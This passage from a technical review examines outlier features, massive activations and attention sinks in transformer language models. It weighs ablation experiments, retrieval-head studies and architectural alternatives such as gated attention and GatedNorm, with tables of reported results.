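| IMDB | 94.7 → 1.8 | 95.4 → 11.0 | 96.8 → 6.5 |
| Cities | 99.7 → 76.4 | 99.4 → 88.2 | 97.7 → 81.5 |
| Sports | 91.0 → 73.5 | 95.0 → 74.5 | 95.0 → 74.0 |
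| Art | 84.0 → 68.0 | 93.5 → 64.0 | 96.0 → 69.5 |
| Technology | 81.0 → 72.0 | 92.5 → 74.9 | 90.0 → 71.0 |
| Celebrity | 92.5 → 82.0 | 95.0 → 73.0 | 93.5 → 71.0 |

In the control, no score fell by more than 1.2 points.

The gap between the two kinds of task is smaller than it looks, because guessing scores about 50% on a true-or-false question and almost 0% on a passkey. Llama 3's score on art facts fell by two thirds, from 43.5 points above chance to 14. Across the fifteen fact results, the models lost an average of 44% of their above-chance accuracy.

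The film-review scores have the opposite problem. Guessing "positive" or "negative" without using the review should score around 50%, not 2%. The disrupted models often gave neither answer. Gemma, for example, produced an offer to help brainstorm a film. These scores therefore measure failure to follow instructions at least as much as failure to understand the review.

Better evidence comes from prompts that contradict the model's knowledge. Jin and colleagues told Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 that New York had become a city in the United Kingdom, then asked whether it was still in the United States. On questions like this, the intact models scored about 50%, and the disrupted models did significantly better. The disruption therefore left some stored facts usable while making the models less influenced by false statements in the prompt. But any damage that kept a model from reading its prompt properly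 could have the same effect.

In the same study, compressing Llama 3 8B with AWQ or SmoothQuant, which protect or rescale outliers, preserved accuracy on all tasks. GPTQ, which doesn't treat outliers separately, reduced accuracy on GSM8K and AQUA to about 75% of the original but had little effect on fact questions. This agrees with the disruption results, but neither AWQ nor SmoothQuant singles out queries and keys, so other outliers may explain the difference. Small rounding errors can also build up over the several steps of a maths problem, whereas the fact questions need only a single true-or-false answer.

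### Damage to retrieval or to attention

The control, which replaces small entries instead of large ones, doesn't rule out general damage to attention, because it changes the attention scores far less than the main test does. For example, if a hypothetical query and key both hold 10 in two entries and 0.5 in the other 126, their dot product is 231.5. Replacing the two large entries in each with the overall average, about 0.65, lowers it to 32.3, while replacing twenty of the small entries raises it only to 234.9. Jin and colleagues found little effect from replacing up to twenty small entries. But a fair control would have to change the scores as much as the main test does.

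Llama 3's perplexity showed clear signs of general damage after the disruption. On film reviews, it rose from 8.4 to 112.6, but only to 8.9 in the control. It also doubled on GSM8K and tripled on AQUA.

Jonasson's analysis of one head in Phi-1 suggests how such damage could arise. One slow pair gives nearly every token a large negative contribution. At short distances this barely matters, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax output. At longer distances, the pair keeps scores low where the faster pairs would otherwise direct attention to tokens at regular intervals. It also creates the head's attention sinks. Of more than 800 tokens, only the end-of-text marker and the first line break have keys that match the average query in this pair, so they receive much of the attention. Removing the large values from such a head would disturb its sinks and scatter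 its attention, even if those values carried no information the model needed to retrieve.

The timing of the disruption may also have made the prompt tasks look worse. A model stores the prompt's keys and reuses them while it writes. If Jin and colleagues stored the altered keys, the prompt's tokens had altered keys while newly written tokens had intact ones. If the large values normally raise every token's attention score by the same amount, they don't change where the head attends. But if only the new tokens get the increase, the head may mostly ignore the prompt. This would harm a worked maths answer or a long passkey much more than a single "true" or "false".

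The replacement also does not show whether the massive values carry information that varies with the input or just a constant. The average over all entries is small, so replacing massive values with it is close to setting them to zero. A true mean ablation would replace each massive value with the average for that same entry in that head. In Gemma 2, substituting the maximum was just as harmful as substituting the average, but the maximum can have the wrong size or sign for a particular entry.

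Jin and colleagues applied the same disruption to two models without RoPE. In Jamba, accuracy fell from 72.8% to 50.2% on GSM8K and from 96.5% to 75.2% on facts about cities. They conclude that massive values mix position and meaning when a model lacks RoPE. A simpler explanation for the milder loss on GSM8K is that only one in eight of Jamba's layers uses attention, so the disruption affected much less of the model. The other model, OPT-2.7B, scored only 5% on GSM8K before the disruption.

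Nobody appears to have independently repeated the disruption experiment. Jonasson and Barbero et al. both confirm where the large values are, but neither confirms that retrieval depends on them.

### Slow entries in retrieval heads

Later experiments targeted retrieval heads, the small set of attention heads that copy information from far back in the text. This makes the test more specific than changing every head at once. Chiang and Yogatama gave three models 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer to a question. They then masked the fastest or slowest quarter of the entries in the retrieval heads:

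| Model | Intact | 32 fastest masked | 32 slowest masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.1% | 53.4% | 15.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 56.7% | 56.9% | 36.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.7% | 56.5% | 0.6% |

In Llama and OLMo, the effect of masking also depended on how far the answer was from the question. With only the 16 slowest entries masked, Llama's accuracy fell from 60.5% to 13.8% when the answer was in the first document, but rose from 48.6% to 52.0% when it was in the last, right before the question. OLMo behaved similarly, while Qwen did badly at every distance. The results for Llama and OLMo are hard to explain as general damage to attention, since both models could still retrieve answers from nearby text.

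Slow entries also tend to have larger query weights, so this experiment can't tell whether retrieval depends on size or slowness. Bayram (2026), in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, tried to separate the two. In his test, a model has to find a random five-character code in 4,096 tokens of text. The table shows how often OLMo 2 7B succeeded after he set entries to zero in its 30 strongest retrieval heads:

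| Entries set to zero in each head | Codes found |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 16 slowest | 88.5% |
| 16 fastest | 100% |
| 16 with the largest query weights | 100% |
| 16 at random | 100% |
| 16 slowest, in other heads of the same layers | 100% |
| 32 slowest | 17.5% |
| 32 at random | 98% |

Removing the 16 slowest entries raised perplexity on ordinary text by only 0.9%, so the damage was mostly to retrieval. In Qwen2.5 7B, the same change reduced the success rate to 31% but also raised perplexity by 10%. All five models that Bayram tested depended on the slow entries. In Mistral 7B, removing them from other heads also did harm until he used a stricter method to identify the retrieval heads. He worked alone, and no one has replicated the results.

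Bayram removed the query entries with the largest weights and did no harm, but this may not contradict Jin and colleagues, because a query entry can be large even when its weights are not. Each entry is the product of a row of weights and the token's normalised vector, so an ordinary weight on an outlier channel can produce a massive value. By choosing entries according to the size of their weights, Bayram may have left many of the massive values in place.

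The massive values needn't be among the slowest entries. In Phi-1, the largest ones are often in the fourth-slowest pair. OLMo 2 has a RoPE base of 500,000, so about half of its 64 pairs turn less than once in 4,096 tokens, and the 16 slowest entries make up only eight of these pairs. It may be that retrieval depends on the slowest pairs because their contribution is stable over long distances, while the largest values in other pairs mainly support attention sinks. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) describes a method that relies on this stability, using only the slow entries to choose which distant tokens a retrieval head should read.

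## Can a model be trained without outlier features?

Removing outliers from a trained model shows whether that model depends on them, but another model might learn to do the same job without them. Researchers test this by training models in which outliers can't form or are less useful, and comparing the results. Models can be trained to do without massive activations and most attention sinks. Outlier dimensions are harder to remove, and models that lose them without a substitute tend to predict text slightly worse.

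One way to train a model without outlier features is to change the optimiser. Kaul and colleagues did this and got a GPT-2 model with a kurtosis of 3 and no loss in perplexity. The other way is to change the architecture.

### Models with one part changed

Sun and colleagues trained a series of 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models from scratch, usually changing one part at a time. They report a training budget of 100 billion tokens, but their settings table lists 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens, which is only 10 billion.

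| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich normalisation | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich normalisation, query-key variant | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh instead of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Feed-forward block with GeLU, no gate | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3,369 |
| Feed-forward block with one linear layer | 12.5 | 58.9% | 688 |
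| Attention blocks instead of feed-forward blocks | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |
| Heads of 8 dimensions instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Attention gate for each channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Attention gate for each head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| One attention gate for each token | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |

Sandwich normalisation adds a second RMSNorm at the end of each block, before the result enters the residual stream:

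$$h_{i+1}=h_i+\mathrm{RMSNorm}\big(F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_i))\big).$$

With 4,096 channels and gains of 1, the block's output vector always has a norm of 64, so no block can add more than 64 to a channel. For a channel to reach 3,818, at least 60 of the model's 64 blocks would have to write to it, although learned gains can loosen this limit. The largest activation falls to 520, while perplexity improves and the attention sinks remain.

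The query-key variant also drops the normalisation of each block's input and normalises only the queries and keys. Sun and colleagues take its low maximum activation of 92 as confirmation that massive activations exist mainly to influence queries and keys. But training may have kept activations small simply because, without input normalisation, a spike of several thousand would go straight into the value vectors and the feed-forward block.

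DynamicTanh replaces the rescaling with a function that treats each channel separately:

$$\mathrm{DyT}(x)=\gamma\tanh(\alpha x)+\beta.$$

With $\alpha=0.5$, $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=0$, DynamicTanh turns (100, 1, 1, 1) into (1, 0.46, 0.46, 0.46), whereas RMSNorm would shrink the small channels to 0.02. A large value no longer shrinks the other channels, so it can't make all spike tokens look alike. The model still developed more sinks than the baseline, again on the first token. Sun and colleagues don't identify how these sinks formed, but they can't have formed by the usual route from massive activations through RMSNorm.

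The choice of feed-forward block affects the size of the spikes much more than it affects whether sinks form. A block that uses GeLU, a smooth nonlinear function, without a gate still produces an activation of 3,369. The linear and attention-only versions have smaller spikes that build up over many layers. Very small attention heads remove most of the sinks but greatly increase perplexity.

Only gating removes both phenomena at no cost. Sun and colleagues took the method from Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, who multiply each attention head's output $Y$ by a learned factor:

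$$Y'=Y\odot\sigma(XW_\theta).$$

Here $X$ is the token's normalised vector, $W_\theta$ is a learned matrix, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, whose output is between 0 and 1. Each head's gate can now switch it off directly. One gate shared by all heads works less well, presumably because it can't switch off one head while leaving another on.

In the 2025 experiments on a 15-billion-parameter model, gating reduced the first token's average share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8% and perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76. Using extra query heads to add about the same number of parameters reduced perplexity only to 5.95, so the added parameters don't fully explain the improvement.

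Within one architecture, better-trained models often have more sinks. When Sun and colleagues doubled the number of training tokens, perplexity fell to 9.5 and the sink ratio rose to 63.3%, while the largest activation halved to 1,848. With a learning rate a quarter of the usual one, perplexity was 11.8 and the sink ratio 18.6%. Sun and colleagues suggest using the sink ratio as a sign of healthy training. This advice doesn't apply to the gated models, which have few sinks but predict text as well as the baseline.

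### Why removal damages a finished model

These results are compatible with the experiment in which Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues deleted the massive activation from LLaMA3 8B and the sinks vanished. The heads in that model had learned to recognise the first token by a key built from its spike channels, so when the spikes were removed, the queries no longer matched it. If the spikes had been unavailable from the start, the model could have learned to build the key from something else, as evidently happened with DynamicTanh.

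Shi and colleagues test this explanation fairly directly in Qwen3-4B. Starting from the layer where the massive activations emerge, they take the channels with the largest RMSNorm gains and set the first token's values in them to zero each time an attention block reads them. In one version they add this mask to an already fine-tuned model, and in the other they fine-tune the model with the mask in place. The table gives average scores on five tests of knowledge and reasoning.

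| Share of channels masked | Mask added after fine-tuning | Mask present during fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| 10% | 64.9 | 64.9 |
| 50% | 64.7 | 64.8 |
| 70% | 64.6 | 64.9 |
| 100% | 37.9 | 62.2 |

Masking every channel after fine-tuning ruins the model. If the mask is present during fine-tuning, the model loses only about 2 points, even though fine-tuning is very short compared with the original training. The model loses more on the maths problems of GSM8K, where it scored 14.6% when fine-tuned with the full mask, against 20.3% without a mask.

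Shi and colleagues conclude that weakening the sinks helps and removing them hurts. They have strong evidence that removal hurts, although masking every channel removes everything the first token contributes to attention, not only its role as a sink. The evidence that weakening the sinks helps is weak. The average gain is at most half a point, and when they added the mask to a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, its scores fell slightly on all five tests they tried.

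The partial mask, which selects channels by gain, also probably does not affect the massive activations much. When Shi and colleagues instead masked the channels with the largest activations, accuracy on PIQA, a test with two choices per question, fell from 80.3% to 49.2%, which is about chance. With the partial mask, accuracy rose to 81.0%. The partial mask therefore probably leaves the few most important channels unmasked, although attention maps do show a weaker sink.

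Gates, too, work better when they are added early. Sun and colleagues added them without hurting performance when they trained models from scratch. Shi and colleagues added gated attention to finished Qwen models during fine-tuning, and accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU was lower than after ordinary fine-tuning: 49.5% versus 53.6% for the 4B model, and 52.7% versus 60.1% for the 8B model.

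### Outliers as a way to rescale everything else

The best argument that outliers are useful comes from Qiu and colleagues on the Qwen team at Alibaba, who proposed in 2026 that an outlier mainly affects the other channels. One large channel makes RMSNorm shrink all the others, so a model can use an outlier to control how strongly the token's other channels affect a block.

For this to work well, the outlier shouldn't have much direct effect on the block's calculation. Qiu and colleagues found that RMSNorm's gain for the outlier channel is tiny. In one of their models, channel 304 is large on nearly every token, and its gain falls as low as 0.004 while most gains stay near 1. The outlier therefore shrinks the other channels through the division but contributes little to the block's input itself. Attention sinks similarly take a large share of the softmax but usually have small value vectors.

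Qiu and colleagues derive a bound for a vector with one outlier. Let $r$ be the outlier's size divided by the length of the whole vector, $\gamma_{\max}$ the largest gain, and $\epsilon\gamma_{\max}$ an upper limit on the outlier's own gain. The root mean square of RMSNorm's output is then at most

$$\gamma_{\max}\sqrt{(1-r^2)+\epsilon^2r^2}.$$

If $\epsilon$ is 0.004, the second term hardly matters. The limit is 0.87 times the largest gain for $r=0.5$, 0.44 times for $r=0.9$ and 0.14 times for $r=0.99$.

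Many outlier dimensions are nearly constant, but even a constant outlier can change what RMSNorm preserves. Suppose the ordinary channels of two tokens have total lengths of 10 and 20. In a model with 4,096 channels and gains of 1, RMSNorm rescales both to 64, which erases the difference. If both tokens also have an outlier of 100, the ordinary channels come out with lengths of 6.4 and 12.6, so a later block can still use the difference in signal strength. This may be one reason why a constant outlier is useful. Qiu and colleagues leave open why training needs rescaling.

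They tested the idea on models with 2 billion parameters, each trained on 120 billion tokens, with and without gated attention:

| Change | Largest activation, ordinary attention | Loss, ordinary attention | Largest activation, gated attention | Loss, gated attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | 1.964 | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Cap activations at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 | 1,000 | 1.958 |
| Cap activations at 10 | – | Training failed | 10 | 1.960 |
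| Sigmoid instead of SiLU in feed-forward blocks | 1,300 | 1.975 | 800 | 1.955 |
| DynamicTanh | 73 | 2.216 | 32 | 2.041 |
| PreAffine | – | – | 640 | 1.954 |
| GatedNorm | – | – | 430 | 1.951 |

Capping the residual stream at 100 also made training fail with ordinary attention. With gated attention, even a cap of 10 raised the loss by only 0.003, or about 0.3% in perplexity. Removing outliers therefore seems to do harm mostly by depriving attention heads of their sinks. The small remaining increase in loss fits the view that outlier dimensions also do something useful, but a difference this small could easily come from the random seed. Sun and colleagues round their reported perplexities to one decimal place, which would hide it.

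The last two rows of the table show tests of substitutes for the outliers. PreAffine multiplies each channel by a learned number before RMSNorm, so an ordinary value in the stream can become large just for the normalisation. This moves the outlier from the stream into the weights. In a larger model, one of these multipliers reached 7.19, while the same channel's gain after the normalisation was only 0.06.

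GatedNorm instead provides the rescaling directly. With $y=\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)$, it computes

$$y'=\sigma\big(W_{\text{up}}\,\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{down}}\,y)\big)\odot y,$$

where the two matrices pass through a narrow layer of, for example, 16 numbers. In the 2-billion-parameter model this adds 3.7 million parameters (about 0.2%) and increases the running time by about 5%.

GatedNorm had the lowest loss in the table. In a model with 24.6 billion parameters and gated attention, it raised the average score on 11 benchmarks from 52.7 to 54.8, though a single maths benchmark accounts for 0.8 of those 2.1 points. The advantage was similar after rounding weights and activations to 4 bits (53.6 against 51.2). The largest deviation of any gain from 1 was also much smaller, so the model no longer had to mute any channel after normalisation. This is what we would expect if the function of outlier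 features is rescaling, since GatedNorm gives the model another way to rescale.

The two groups plainly disagree only about DynamicTanh. Sun and colleagues found that it did not hurt performance, while Qiu and colleagues found that it raised the loss by 0.252 over the baseline, or perplexity by about 29%. (Their paper gives the gap as 0.259, which is the difference from the gated baseline.) The learning rate may explain much of this disagreement. Qiu and colleagues trained the baseline with a peak rate of 0.0043, but their DynamicTanh model failed to train at 0.001 and worked only at 0.0005. Sun and colleagues used 0.0003 throughout. Perhaps DynamicTanh is adequate at low learning rates, and normalisation is useful because it makes higher ones possible. The models also differ in size and other settings, so testing this explanation would require a sweep of learning rates in the same model.

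### A separate stream for the answer

Another theory is that massive activations arise because the residual stream serves both as scratch space for the blocks and as the source of the model's final answer. If massive activations are a makeshift way to keep something stable in a stream that every block can change, storing the answer separately should make them unnecessary.

*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* tests this with two streams. Blocks can write to and erase from the scratch stream $D$. The answer stream $C$ only ever receives additions,

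$$C_\ell=C_{\ell-1}+c_\ell\,P(D_\ell),$$

where $c_\ell$ is a gate between 0 and 1 and $P$ is a learned map. By the end of training, the model makes its predictions from $C$ alone. The table shows results at 290 million parameters. The size ratio divides the average magnitude of the largest channel by that of the median channel. The concentration is the top channel's magnitude on the first token divided by its average over all tokens, so 1 means that the first token isn't special.

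| Stream that the model reads for its predictions | Size ratio | Concentration on first token |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary residual stream | 28.3 | 1.01 |
| Ordinary stream, with normalised queries and keys | 6.8 | 0.13 |
| Answer stream | 7.0 | 3.36 |
| Answer stream, with a penalty on additions | 6.3 | 4.69 |

The outlier reappeared on the first token of the answer stream, and a penalty for adding to that stream made the outlier more concentrated. The paper presents this as evidence that massive activations serve a function and re-emerge wherever the model reads its answer.

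That conclusion is too strong. The map $P$ starts out as a plain copy, and the outlier is in channel 22 of both streams, so the answer stream may have inherited it from the scratch stream. An average ratio of 7 is also modest, and in the ordinary model the outlier is no larger on the first token than elsewhere, which makes it an outlier dimension. Normalising the queries and keys removed the concentration on the first token at a similar perplexity, which is evidence against the idea that the model needs this concentration.

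The test makes one theory less likely, since separating the answer from the scratch work wasn't enough to get rid of outliers. It provides little evidence for or against the theory that attention heads need a way to do nothing, because the heads in the two-stream model still use softmax and have no gate. The models are also weak, with perplexities between 55 and 58, and each design had only one training run.

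### Released models

Developers have already put some of these changes into large models. The Qwen team, for example, built gated attention into Qwen3-Next. Qiu and colleagues report that its attention sinks are weaker than those in the other models they examined. They also report that no value in its residual stream exceeds 38.5, while two channels in the older Qwen3-235B exceed 1,000. Gating doesn't explain the whole difference, because most of the newer model's layers use linear attention, which also lowers the peak. Channel 1572 in Qwen3-Next is still consistently the largest across tokens, so a released model can lack massive activations and still have an outlier dimension.

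The same is true of OpenAI's GPT-OSS, which has learned sinks instead of gates. DeepSeek-V3, which has neither substitute, shows attention sinks, massive activations and outlier dimensions.

Gating is also used in much larger models. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) report in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* that Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, uses gated attention in 24 of its 93 layers and linear attention in the other 69. Its developers advertise a million-token context and report benchmark scores, but they report no measurements of sinks or activations, so it isn't publicly known whether the model still has outlier features.

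### Retrieval from long texts

Perplexity is a poor measure of whether a model can still find information in its prompt, because most words in ordinary text are predictable from the few before them. Sun and colleagues measured only perplexity, and neither Qiu and colleagues in 2026 nor Shi and colleagues tested long texts. Their results therefore do not show whether outliers help with retrieval.

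The 2025 paper on gated attention did test this. It reports a gain of more than 10 points on *RULER* (2024), a set of artificial tasks in which a model has to retrieve items from a long text, follow chains of references, combine scattered information and answer questions. *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) lists scores by length for an ordinary and a gated model:

| Length of text in tokens | Ordinary attention | Gated attention |
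|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 88.9 | 90.6 |
| 8,000 | 85.9 | 87.1 |
| 16,000 | 83.2 | 84.6 |
| 32,000 | 79.5 | 79.8 |
| 64,000 | 37.5 | 66.6 |
| 128,000 | 31.7 | 58.8 |

The two papers probably describe the same pair of models, since their scores on other benchmarks agree to the first decimal place. The table is therefore not an independent replication.

Up to 32,000 tokens the two models score nearly the same, so a model can handle these tasks with almost no attention sinks. For the two longest lengths, the researchers stretched the position encoding with YaRN, and the ordinary model lost more than half of its score while the gated one lost much less. One explanation is that heads with a sink rely on a finely tuned match between queries and the sink's key, which the stretching disturbs, while a gate doesn't depend on position in this way.

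The comparison can't show that removing the sinks caused the improvement, because the gate also puts a nonlinear step between two matrices that would otherwise act as one. Qiu, Wang and colleagues attribute part of the gate's benefit to that step. The comparison also doesn't show that retrieval works without any outliers, because gated models such as Qwen3-Next keep their outlier dimensions. A long-context test of models with GatedNorm would come closer to answering that question.

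Rizwan and colleagues tried to separate the effects in four models of about a million parameters each. Gating didn't reduce the sinks at that size, while changing only the training objective removed nearly all of them. Sinks, large activations and the tendency to miss facts at certain positions varied independently. Results from models this small are weak evidence about Kimi K3, but the effects can also be separated in larger models. In the 2025 experiments, a gate shared across heads shrank the activations but still left 30.1% of the attention on the first token.
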